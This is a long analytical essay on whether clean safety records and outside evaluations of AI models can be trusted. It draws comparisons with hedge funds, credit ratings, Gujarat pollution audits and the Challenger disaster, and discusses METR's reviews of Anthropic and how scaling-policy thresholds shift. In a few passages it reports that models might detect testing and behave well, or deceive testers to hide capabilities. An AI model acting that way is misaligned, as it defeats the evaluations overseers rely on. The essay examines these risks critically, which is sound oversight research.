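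Oz, the fund manager in Foster and Young's argument, must take risks to look good because he has to beat a benchmark. An evaluator has less need to take risks because it looks good if nothing happens, and when disasters are rare, usually nothing happens even if the testing was worthless. Only the simpler part of Foster and Young's argument carries over to evaluators, which is that someone without skill can have the same record as someone with it for a long time and collect the same fees meanwhile.

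Outsiders can check how an evaluator works, which is one advantage evaluators have over hedge funds. Hedge fund managers hide their strategies to stop others from copying them, and Foster and Young compared this to a car market in which every engine is locked in a black box. An evaluator can publish its methods, let others repeat its tests, or submit to a planted-flaw test. Any of these could reveal within weeks whether the evaluator is careful, something its record might not reveal even after decades.

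The quality of a test can matter more than its size. Suppose a team of experts who spend a week attacking a model succeed 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. If they fail, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, about 4,400 fixed prompts would be needed for the same effect when the harm rate in question is one in a thousand. If the experts succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed attempt in the first case. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a laboratory has to try the attack on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur found that laboratories often have such models but hardly ever report the result.

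Evaluators can also learn from near-failures. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, rather than just whether a single answer was harmful. Many queries that seemed to fail had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers then used the most dangerous queries in a sample of 900 to forecast the worst among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will send. If they do, an evaluator could learn that a model was close to failing even though it passed the test.

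### Who is left after the failures

Clients can only choose among evaluators or funds that still exist. Lo illustrated this selection effect with funds whose managers have no skill, so their true Sharpe ratios are zero. The best performer out of five such funds will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 on average. The best out of 30 will average 2.04, higher than the 1.94 of Capital Decimation Partners. An investor who saw only the best fund would think its manager very talented.

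Bernhardt and Nosal (2013), in *Gambling for Dollars*, cite an estimate that leaving failed funds out of hedge fund databases raises measured returns by four percent. In their own model, investors withdraw money from any fund that returns less than some minimum. Good managers reach the minimum without doing anything unusual. Weak managers choose whatever gives them the best chance of reaching it, even if falling short would mean a complete loss, because investors will leave whether they miss by a little or a lot. The weak managers who survive have been lucky, and their later returns tend to disappoint.

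The model also contains the best argument for trusting a long record. Weak managers fail more often, so the average quality of those who remain rises, and investors can sensibly demand less of an experienced manager. The same would be true of evaluators. If 20 careful and 20 careless evaluators of the kind described above each cleared 20 models, about 16 of the careful ones and 7 of the careless ones would still have clean records. After 73 clearances each, about 10 of the careful ones and probably none of the careless ones would.

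But by then, about 30 of the 40 evaluators would have cleared a model that caused a disaster. Investors can tolerate discovering bad managers only when their funds collapse, because most investors have other investments. The public, however, needs to know which evaluators are careless before the first disaster that kills many people.

### Clean records at several companies

Pooling AI companies' records may add little evidence about the risk of disaster if their models share serious weaknesses. If five companies have each released 20 models without a disaster, the rule of three puts the risk per model below 3%, treating the 100 releases as independent trials. With shared weaknesses, those releases may provide little more evidence than 20 would, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

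Past data may give no hint of a rare shared shock. In Lo's model, which explained AIG's mistake, such a shock barely affects the overall correlation. Even with 100 times the variance of ordinary movements, a one-in-a-thousand shock would raise the correlation to only about 10%. AI companies that have never had a disaster could be exposed to such a shock, and their records so far would look the same.

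Researchers can measure how often AI models make the same smaller mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also affect evaluators who use AI to grade AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of the weaker ones because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

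Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

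Pairwise correlations can still understate how often all models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that pairwise correlations implied. Chen compares this gap to a known weakness of the financial models that banks used for pooled debt, the kind of asset AIG had covered. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer in mathematics is very different from a catastrophe. Still, the three studies make it hard to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

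Tests of a single model can be correlated in the same way. Many prompts in a test set are variations on each other, so 500 prompts may provide only as much information as 150 independent ones. In the extreme case, a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, so a thousand clean answers provide no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. As clean tests accumulate, it becomes more likely that the software has no faults, but also that the tests all pass or fail together. If the software is simple enough that it might be faultless, as with some nuclear reactor protection systems, more clean tests cannot reduce the assessor's confidence. If faultlessness is ruled out, and hardly anyone would claim it for a large AI model, a long enough clean run can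 eventually reduce that confidence.

### A new model and the old record

Companies also change their products while they build up a record. Makers of self-driving cars have studied this problem longer than AI developers have. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, the same figure a RAND Corporation study reached.

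Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, examined how much other evidence could reduce the number of test miles needed. If engineers already had good reason to be 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million clean miles would be enough. If they were only 10% confident, they would need 476 million.

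They then supposed that version A of the car had driven its 69 million clean miles and the company replaced it with version B. How many more B must drive depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the engineers are 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did, even though they know more than when they started. A's total was low because they had strong independent reasons to trust its design, whereas for B they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues also found that past a certain point, a longer record for A increases the number of miles B needs. An almost perfect record makes it more likely that A was exceptionally safe, and B may not be.

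Even a change of surroundings makes a clean record much weaker evidence of safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

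A new AI model is a larger change than a new season. The developer has usually trained it to do things the old one could not, and people will find new uses for it. The abilities that make it worth releasing may include dangerous ones, so even 80% confidence that it is no more dangerous than the old one could be hard to justify. If so, a company that replaces its models every few months can go years without a disaster and still have very little evidence about how safe its current model is.

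## What do AI evaluators and auditors gain from finding nothing?

If clients cannot tell careful evaluators from careless ones by their records, both can stay in business for years. Careful evaluators spend more on each test, so they need an incentive to keep doing so, and the companies they examine control many of the possible incentives.

The most obvious gain is money, because a company that pays for its own audit can pay less next time or hire another auditor. Access matters at least as much in AI, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. The developer also chooses who tests its next model, so an evaluator that wants to keep working in the field has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. If the contract lets the developer approve the report, the developer can keep an unwelcome finding from the public without having to dispute it.

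Companies can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this led to both short testing periods and limited access.

### The price of a false alarm

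Suppose an evaluator sees signs that a model is dangerous and puts the probability that it really is at *q*. If the evaluator raises the alarm and the model is safe, the developer loses some sales and hires someone else next time, which costs the evaluator 1. If the evaluator keeps quiet and the model is dangerous, it stands to lose future work worth 10, but only if a disaster follows. Say that even a dangerous model causes one only 2% of the time. An evaluator that cared about nothing but its own business would then speak up only if

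*q* × 0.02 × 10 > (1 − *q*) × 1,

which means that *q* must be above 83%.

The public would want the alarm raised at a much lower probability. If the public loses 1,000 from a disaster and 1 from a false alarm that delays benefits, the alarm is worth raising whenever *q* is above about 5%. When *q* is between 5% and 83%, the evaluator does better by staying silent about something the public would want to know. I made up these figures because nobody has measured the real ones, but the gap between the two thresholds exists whenever the evaluator bears a smaller share of the loss from a disaster than from a false alarm.

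Even a correct alarm usually looks like a false one, because there is a 98% chance that no disaster follows if the developer ignores it, and none follows if the developer fixes the model. If the developer held every alarm against the evaluator, the condition would become 0.2*q* > 1, which is impossible because *q* is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

Some evaluators have an incentive to find problems. A research group that depends on donations may gain attention and new donors from an alarming discovery, which makes it more willing to report one and could make it too willing. Most of the evidence on whether this incentive is stronger than the incentive to find nothing comes from older kinds of inspection.

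### Who paid for credit ratings

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The difference disappeared once S&P charged them too, because S&P became more generous, but only towards bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where it had the most to gain.

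The same arrangement was in place when banks began to sell huge quantities of mortgage debt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities were later downgraded. The downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because AIG believed much the same models even though it had its own money at stake.

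*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides better evidence of bias. It examines 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are pools of debt cut into slices that absorb losses in turn. One leading agency often gave a triple-A rating to a larger share of a pool than its main model supported. These adjustments were largest for the pools that did worst in the model, and the pools with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Honest faith in a bad model would not explain why the agency repeatedly departed from it in the issuers' favor.

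Large customers seem to have received especially generous ratings. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage securities with the same rating. In the boom years from 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers, evidently because some suspected that those issuers' ratings were less reliable. The large issuers' securities also fell further in price later.

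Reputation restrains rating agencies in some markets. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2003) used bond prices to check whether agencies had delayed bad news to please issuers. They found no sign of this in roughly 2,000 rating changes, and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more than the conflict of interest. But that market had a great many issuers, and losing any one of them would seldom have hurt an agency much. In contrast, a handful of banks put together many of the mortgage securities, and each could take a whole series of deals to another agency. AI evaluators also depend on a small number of clients, since only a few companies build the most advanced models.

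### The auditors of Gujarat

The rating studies are observational, so other explanations for their results are always possible. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor.

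The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers repeated some of their readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors had chosen the result in advance. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit.

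The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of factories under the old rules. This was a modest change on average, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly on factories assigned to them by lottery but kept giving flattering reports on factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

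The experiment is the best evidence that an auditor's incentives change its findings, but auditing pollution differs from testing AI for rare disasters. The pollution was common, and an engineer with the right instruments could soon expose a false reading. An AI evaluator that overlooks a one-in-a-million failure is unlikely to be caught by someone repeating the test. Most of AI's dangerous abilities also have no agreed limit, so an evaluator can soften a judgment without falsifying a number.

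### The terms on which evaluators see AI models

AI evaluation in late 2026 differs from both of these cases because some of the best-known evaluators do not charge the companies they evaluate. METR lives mainly on donations, has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does use many free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. In August, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. No single developer could therefore close it by refusing to pay.

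Taxpayers fund the government institutes, the largest of which is Britain's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither depends on fees from the companies it examines, though each depends on ministers or officials who may want AI firms to prosper. The British institute has said that it does not declare any system safe, and to that extent it avoids selling tail risk.

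Money is therefore the weakest of the four pressures on these bodies, and access is the strongest. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Several groups may have to share one capped connection, so they cannot run large tests before the release date. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a badly behaved model could do harm during training or the developer's own tests.

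Short tests may not establish the limits of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to set one. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic to judge how large an advance the model was. An evaluator that depends on the developer for evidence as well as access is less likely to catch the developer's mistakes.

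The terms varied widely even between one nonprofit and one company in the same year:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Anthropic's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four companies' internal AI agents, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Could redact its own information or leave the study silently, but could not block the report |
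| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September | The model for 10 business days, plus scores and answers from Anthropic | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

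A veto can affect a report even if nobody uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its review. This rules out open censorship, but reviewers who know about a veto may still write a milder first draft.

METR has acknowledged, unusually for an evaluator, that its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. It did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is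 often good practice, but it creates a bias if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard.

Letting companies leave silently can bias the results, just as omitting failed funds biases a hedge fund database. Readers know which four companies stayed to the end, but they would not necessarily know if a fifth had withdrawn because it expected bad results.

Anthropic has since offered evaluators better terms. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, and set out the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners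 who work inside the banks they oversee, though banks cannot dismiss their examiners and Anthropic's evaluators are there at its invitation.

### Certificates for AI agents

Private certification is closer to the credit-rating business. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has written a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). A business can have its agent audited against the standard and then buy insurance for it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insurers across the industry consider such audits, and perhaps refuse to insure companies that don't meet certain standards. Their co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

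A company that needs a certificate to get insurance has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. But the insurer loses money if the certificate is wrong, so it has a reason to check the auditor's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Trout and colleagues also want an accreditation scheme for auditors and regular tests of the insured systems. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as a successful precedent.

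This safeguard applies only to losses the insurer would have to pay. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet absorb, such as a failure at one model provider that affects many customers at once. An insurer that followed this advice would want the certificate to be right about everyday failures, but would have no financial stake in whether it was right about the excluded catastrophe.

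Certification without such a check has failed before. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) had already found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards did not keep them out.

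### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Access does not seem to have made METR lenient toward Anthropic, which has given it more access than most companies have. METR has criticized Anthropic repeatedly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

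A sharper disagreement followed in November. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report, and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

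The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' work, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

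According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews before METR reached its main estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

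Outsiders can check only part of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be right, and publishing it could even increase the danger. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment, and Brinsa reports that METR told them they were relying on it more than would be ideal.

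These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still contradict it in public. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if the stakes were higher, because in both the May and November reviews METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. That conclusion may have been correct. Nobody yet knows whether a company would keep inviting an evaluator that publicly called the company's most profitable model too dangerous to use.

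### How closely evaluators resemble sellers of tail risk

Evaluators receive their reward before anyone knows whether the model will cause a disaster. A certifier collects its fee when it issues the certificate, and a nonprofit gains standing and further access when it publishes a review. The model may then stay in use for months or years, and people may find dangerous uses for it that no test covered.

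AI evaluators and auditors would also escape most of the loss from a disaster they failed to foresee. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. These settlements came many years after the agencies had earned their fees and were small compared with the losses on the securities. TRUSTe's $200,000 settlement would hardly deter anyone. METR charges no fee that a court could take back, and its reputation is worth very little compared with the harm from an AI catastrophe.

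Whether the public can see the risk depends on the evaluator. A certificate alone shows almost nothing about how thoroughly the auditor looked. METR publishes its methods and the terms of its access, and says when redactions affect its conclusions, so readers can at least see the limits of the evidence. Buyers of triple-A mortgage securities usually could not.

The comparison with finance is weakest for mission-driven nonprofits such as METR. People sell put options to earn the premium, but many people who test AI took up the work because they fear a disaster, and METR's donors fund it to learn about such dangers. If METR overlooked one, it would fail at what its staff and donors care about most. Reputation also matters more to an evaluator whose main asset is its credibility.

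Evaluators with a mission still need access, however, and the mission may even give them a respectable reason to soften their findings. An evaluator who thinks that a softer sentence will preserve access for more important work next year could be right, but the same reasoning could justify another softer sentence next year.

Not every evaluator will be a nonprofit. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is Anthropic's business partner and helps companies adopt its models, so it has a commercial interest in the models' success that METR does not. It can still do honest work, but it has no donors or nonprofit mission to protect it from the pressures the rating agencies faced.

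## What do AI companies gain from claiming a safety margin?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. METR and other outside evaluators can criticize the decision but cannot forbid it. A developer that persuades customers, investors and regulators that its model is well short of dangerous can start selling it immediately.

Releasing a model early can be worth a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a new model brought in only a tenth of that, delaying it by three months would cost $1.7 billion, and some customers who left for a competitor might not return. A company earns as much from an exaggerated safety margin as from a real one until a disaster reveals the exaggeration.

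### How companies claim a margin

Anthropic published the first policy for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. These policies generally set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model too dangerous to use without stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

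Anthropic at first expressed its safety margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. Its tests for dangerous abilities were meant to give warning while the threshold was still a sixfold increase away, and it planned to run them every time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that passed one round of tests should therefore not become dangerous before the next.

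Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that a warning comes before a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development.

To show that a model is below a threshold, developers often give it tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. If it fails those, it probably cannot do the dangerous one either. But once it passes them, the developer has to invent harder tasks or find another argument.

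In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) objects that a model able to deceive its testers could hide what it can do, so the testers have to assume the honesty they need to establish. He concludes that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless. That conclusion is too strong for models that cannot yet deceive their testers reliably, but he cites experiments suggesting that the best models were close to having that ability. He also points out that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 after concluding only that it was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

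Companies increasingly rely on a safety case, a written argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses a series of numbered claims to argue that the company's models would not sabotage its work. The first claim sets out what to expect before examining the model, based partly on experience with earlier models. The second covers tests of the model's behavior. The clean record of earlier models is weak evidence about a more capable successor, so the case has to rest mainly on the other evidence.

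Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each one must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough, so the people who judge the safety margin work for the company that profits from it.

### How a margin shrinks without an accident

Anthropic gave up its sixfold safety buffer after 13 months. In October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the number with informal estimates and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The company thought this added very little risk, and it may have been right, but outsiders no longer had a stated figure to compare the buffer with.

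Anthropic also came to rely on judgment instead of measurement when assessing whether AI could automate AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, models did too well on its best tests of this kind for the results to set an upper limit on their abilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic still judged that it had not crossed the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE.

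The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. During that time, Anthropic's protection against chemical and biological misuse was weaker than the company believed, and no accident exposed the weakness.

Companies can also move the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway process, and that a steady trend might simply continue. The distinction is sensible, but it lets AI take over much more of the research before the threshold applies. METR later thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July,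 a week after the change took effect, though the timing doesn't show why Anthropic made the change.

A company can narrow its safeguards too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. OpenAI narrowed its framework in 2025 by dropping persuasion, one of the four dangers in the original version, and leaving it to its other policies.

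Gregoire Tournant secretly moved Structured Alpha's hedges further from the market, whereas Anthropic dates and explains every change to its policy. Some of these changes have tightened the policy by adding thresholds, outside reviews of some risk reports, and a rule that Anthropic must disclose any redactions.

The largest change concerned competitors. Until February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if necessary in only two situations:

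- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait for a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while the lead lasts.
- If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to.

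OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might follow its own framework only if others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic argues in its defense that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Such honesty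 helps outsiders judge the safety margin. But if every company makes its caution depend on its competitors, one careless developer can reduce the margin at all of them.

### The margin on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

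The 24 successful flights before the accident did little to settle the disagreement. Such a run had a 79% chance if the engineers were right (0.99²⁴) and was almost certain if the managers were. The run therefore favored the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

NASA had also claimed a margin for the part that failed. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the damage needed to make a seal fail in a test, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. Likewise, if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge is not safe just because the rest of the beam is intact. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised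 against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers had exaggerated to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure. Either way, the agency kept flying.

AI companies have had disagreements of this kind. Trout cites a 2024 newspaper report in which OpenAI employees said that the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't seem to have divided people in the same way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. Anthropic also has to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can challenge a margin they don't believe.

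### What care is worth to a company

Economists have a simple model of how careful a company will be. It chooses the amount of spending on care, *x*, that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*L*, *W*),

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, *L* is the harm the disaster would do, and *W* is the most the company can pay. The company counts whichever of *L* and *W* is smaller. Society would prefer it to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) · *L*, because somebody bears the whole harm whether the company can pay or not.

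Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does $1,000 billion of harm, and that spending $1 billion would halve this chance. The spending would prevent an expected 0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion of harm, so it is well worth the cost to society. But a company able to pay only $100 billion would save an expected 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion, so it would expect to lose $0.5 billion overall by spending the money.

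The gap remains if the company can spend any amount it likes. Suppose each additional billion dollars halves the risk, so that *p*(*x*) = 0.01 × 2⁻ˣ, with *x* in billions. Society would want the company to keep spending until another dollar of care prevented only a dollar of expected harm, which happens at about $2.8 billion, when the risk has fallen to 0.14% a year. The company able to pay $100 billion would spend nothing, because even its first dollar of care would save it only 69 cents.

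The figures are invented, and the model assumes that the company knows the risk and cares only about money. It also assumes that courts will hold the company liable for all the harm it causes. If the company might escape some of that liability, it has even less reason to take care.

### Can the largest developers pay?

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman thinks someone could use AI to do more harm than either.

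Trout considers a much smaller bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could clearly pay it. In 2025, Trout thought it very plausible that it would bankrupt many of the startups, though Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money.

Anthropic has since grown too large for that worry to apply. Its valuation had reached $965 billion by mid-2026 (PitchBook, 2026), and it has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But Rijo reports that it has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. If a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers might compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

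Friedman and Trout can both be right, since they consider losses of very different sizes. They disagree more about why companies take too little care. Trout had earlier argued that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause, and he was surprised to change his mind. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

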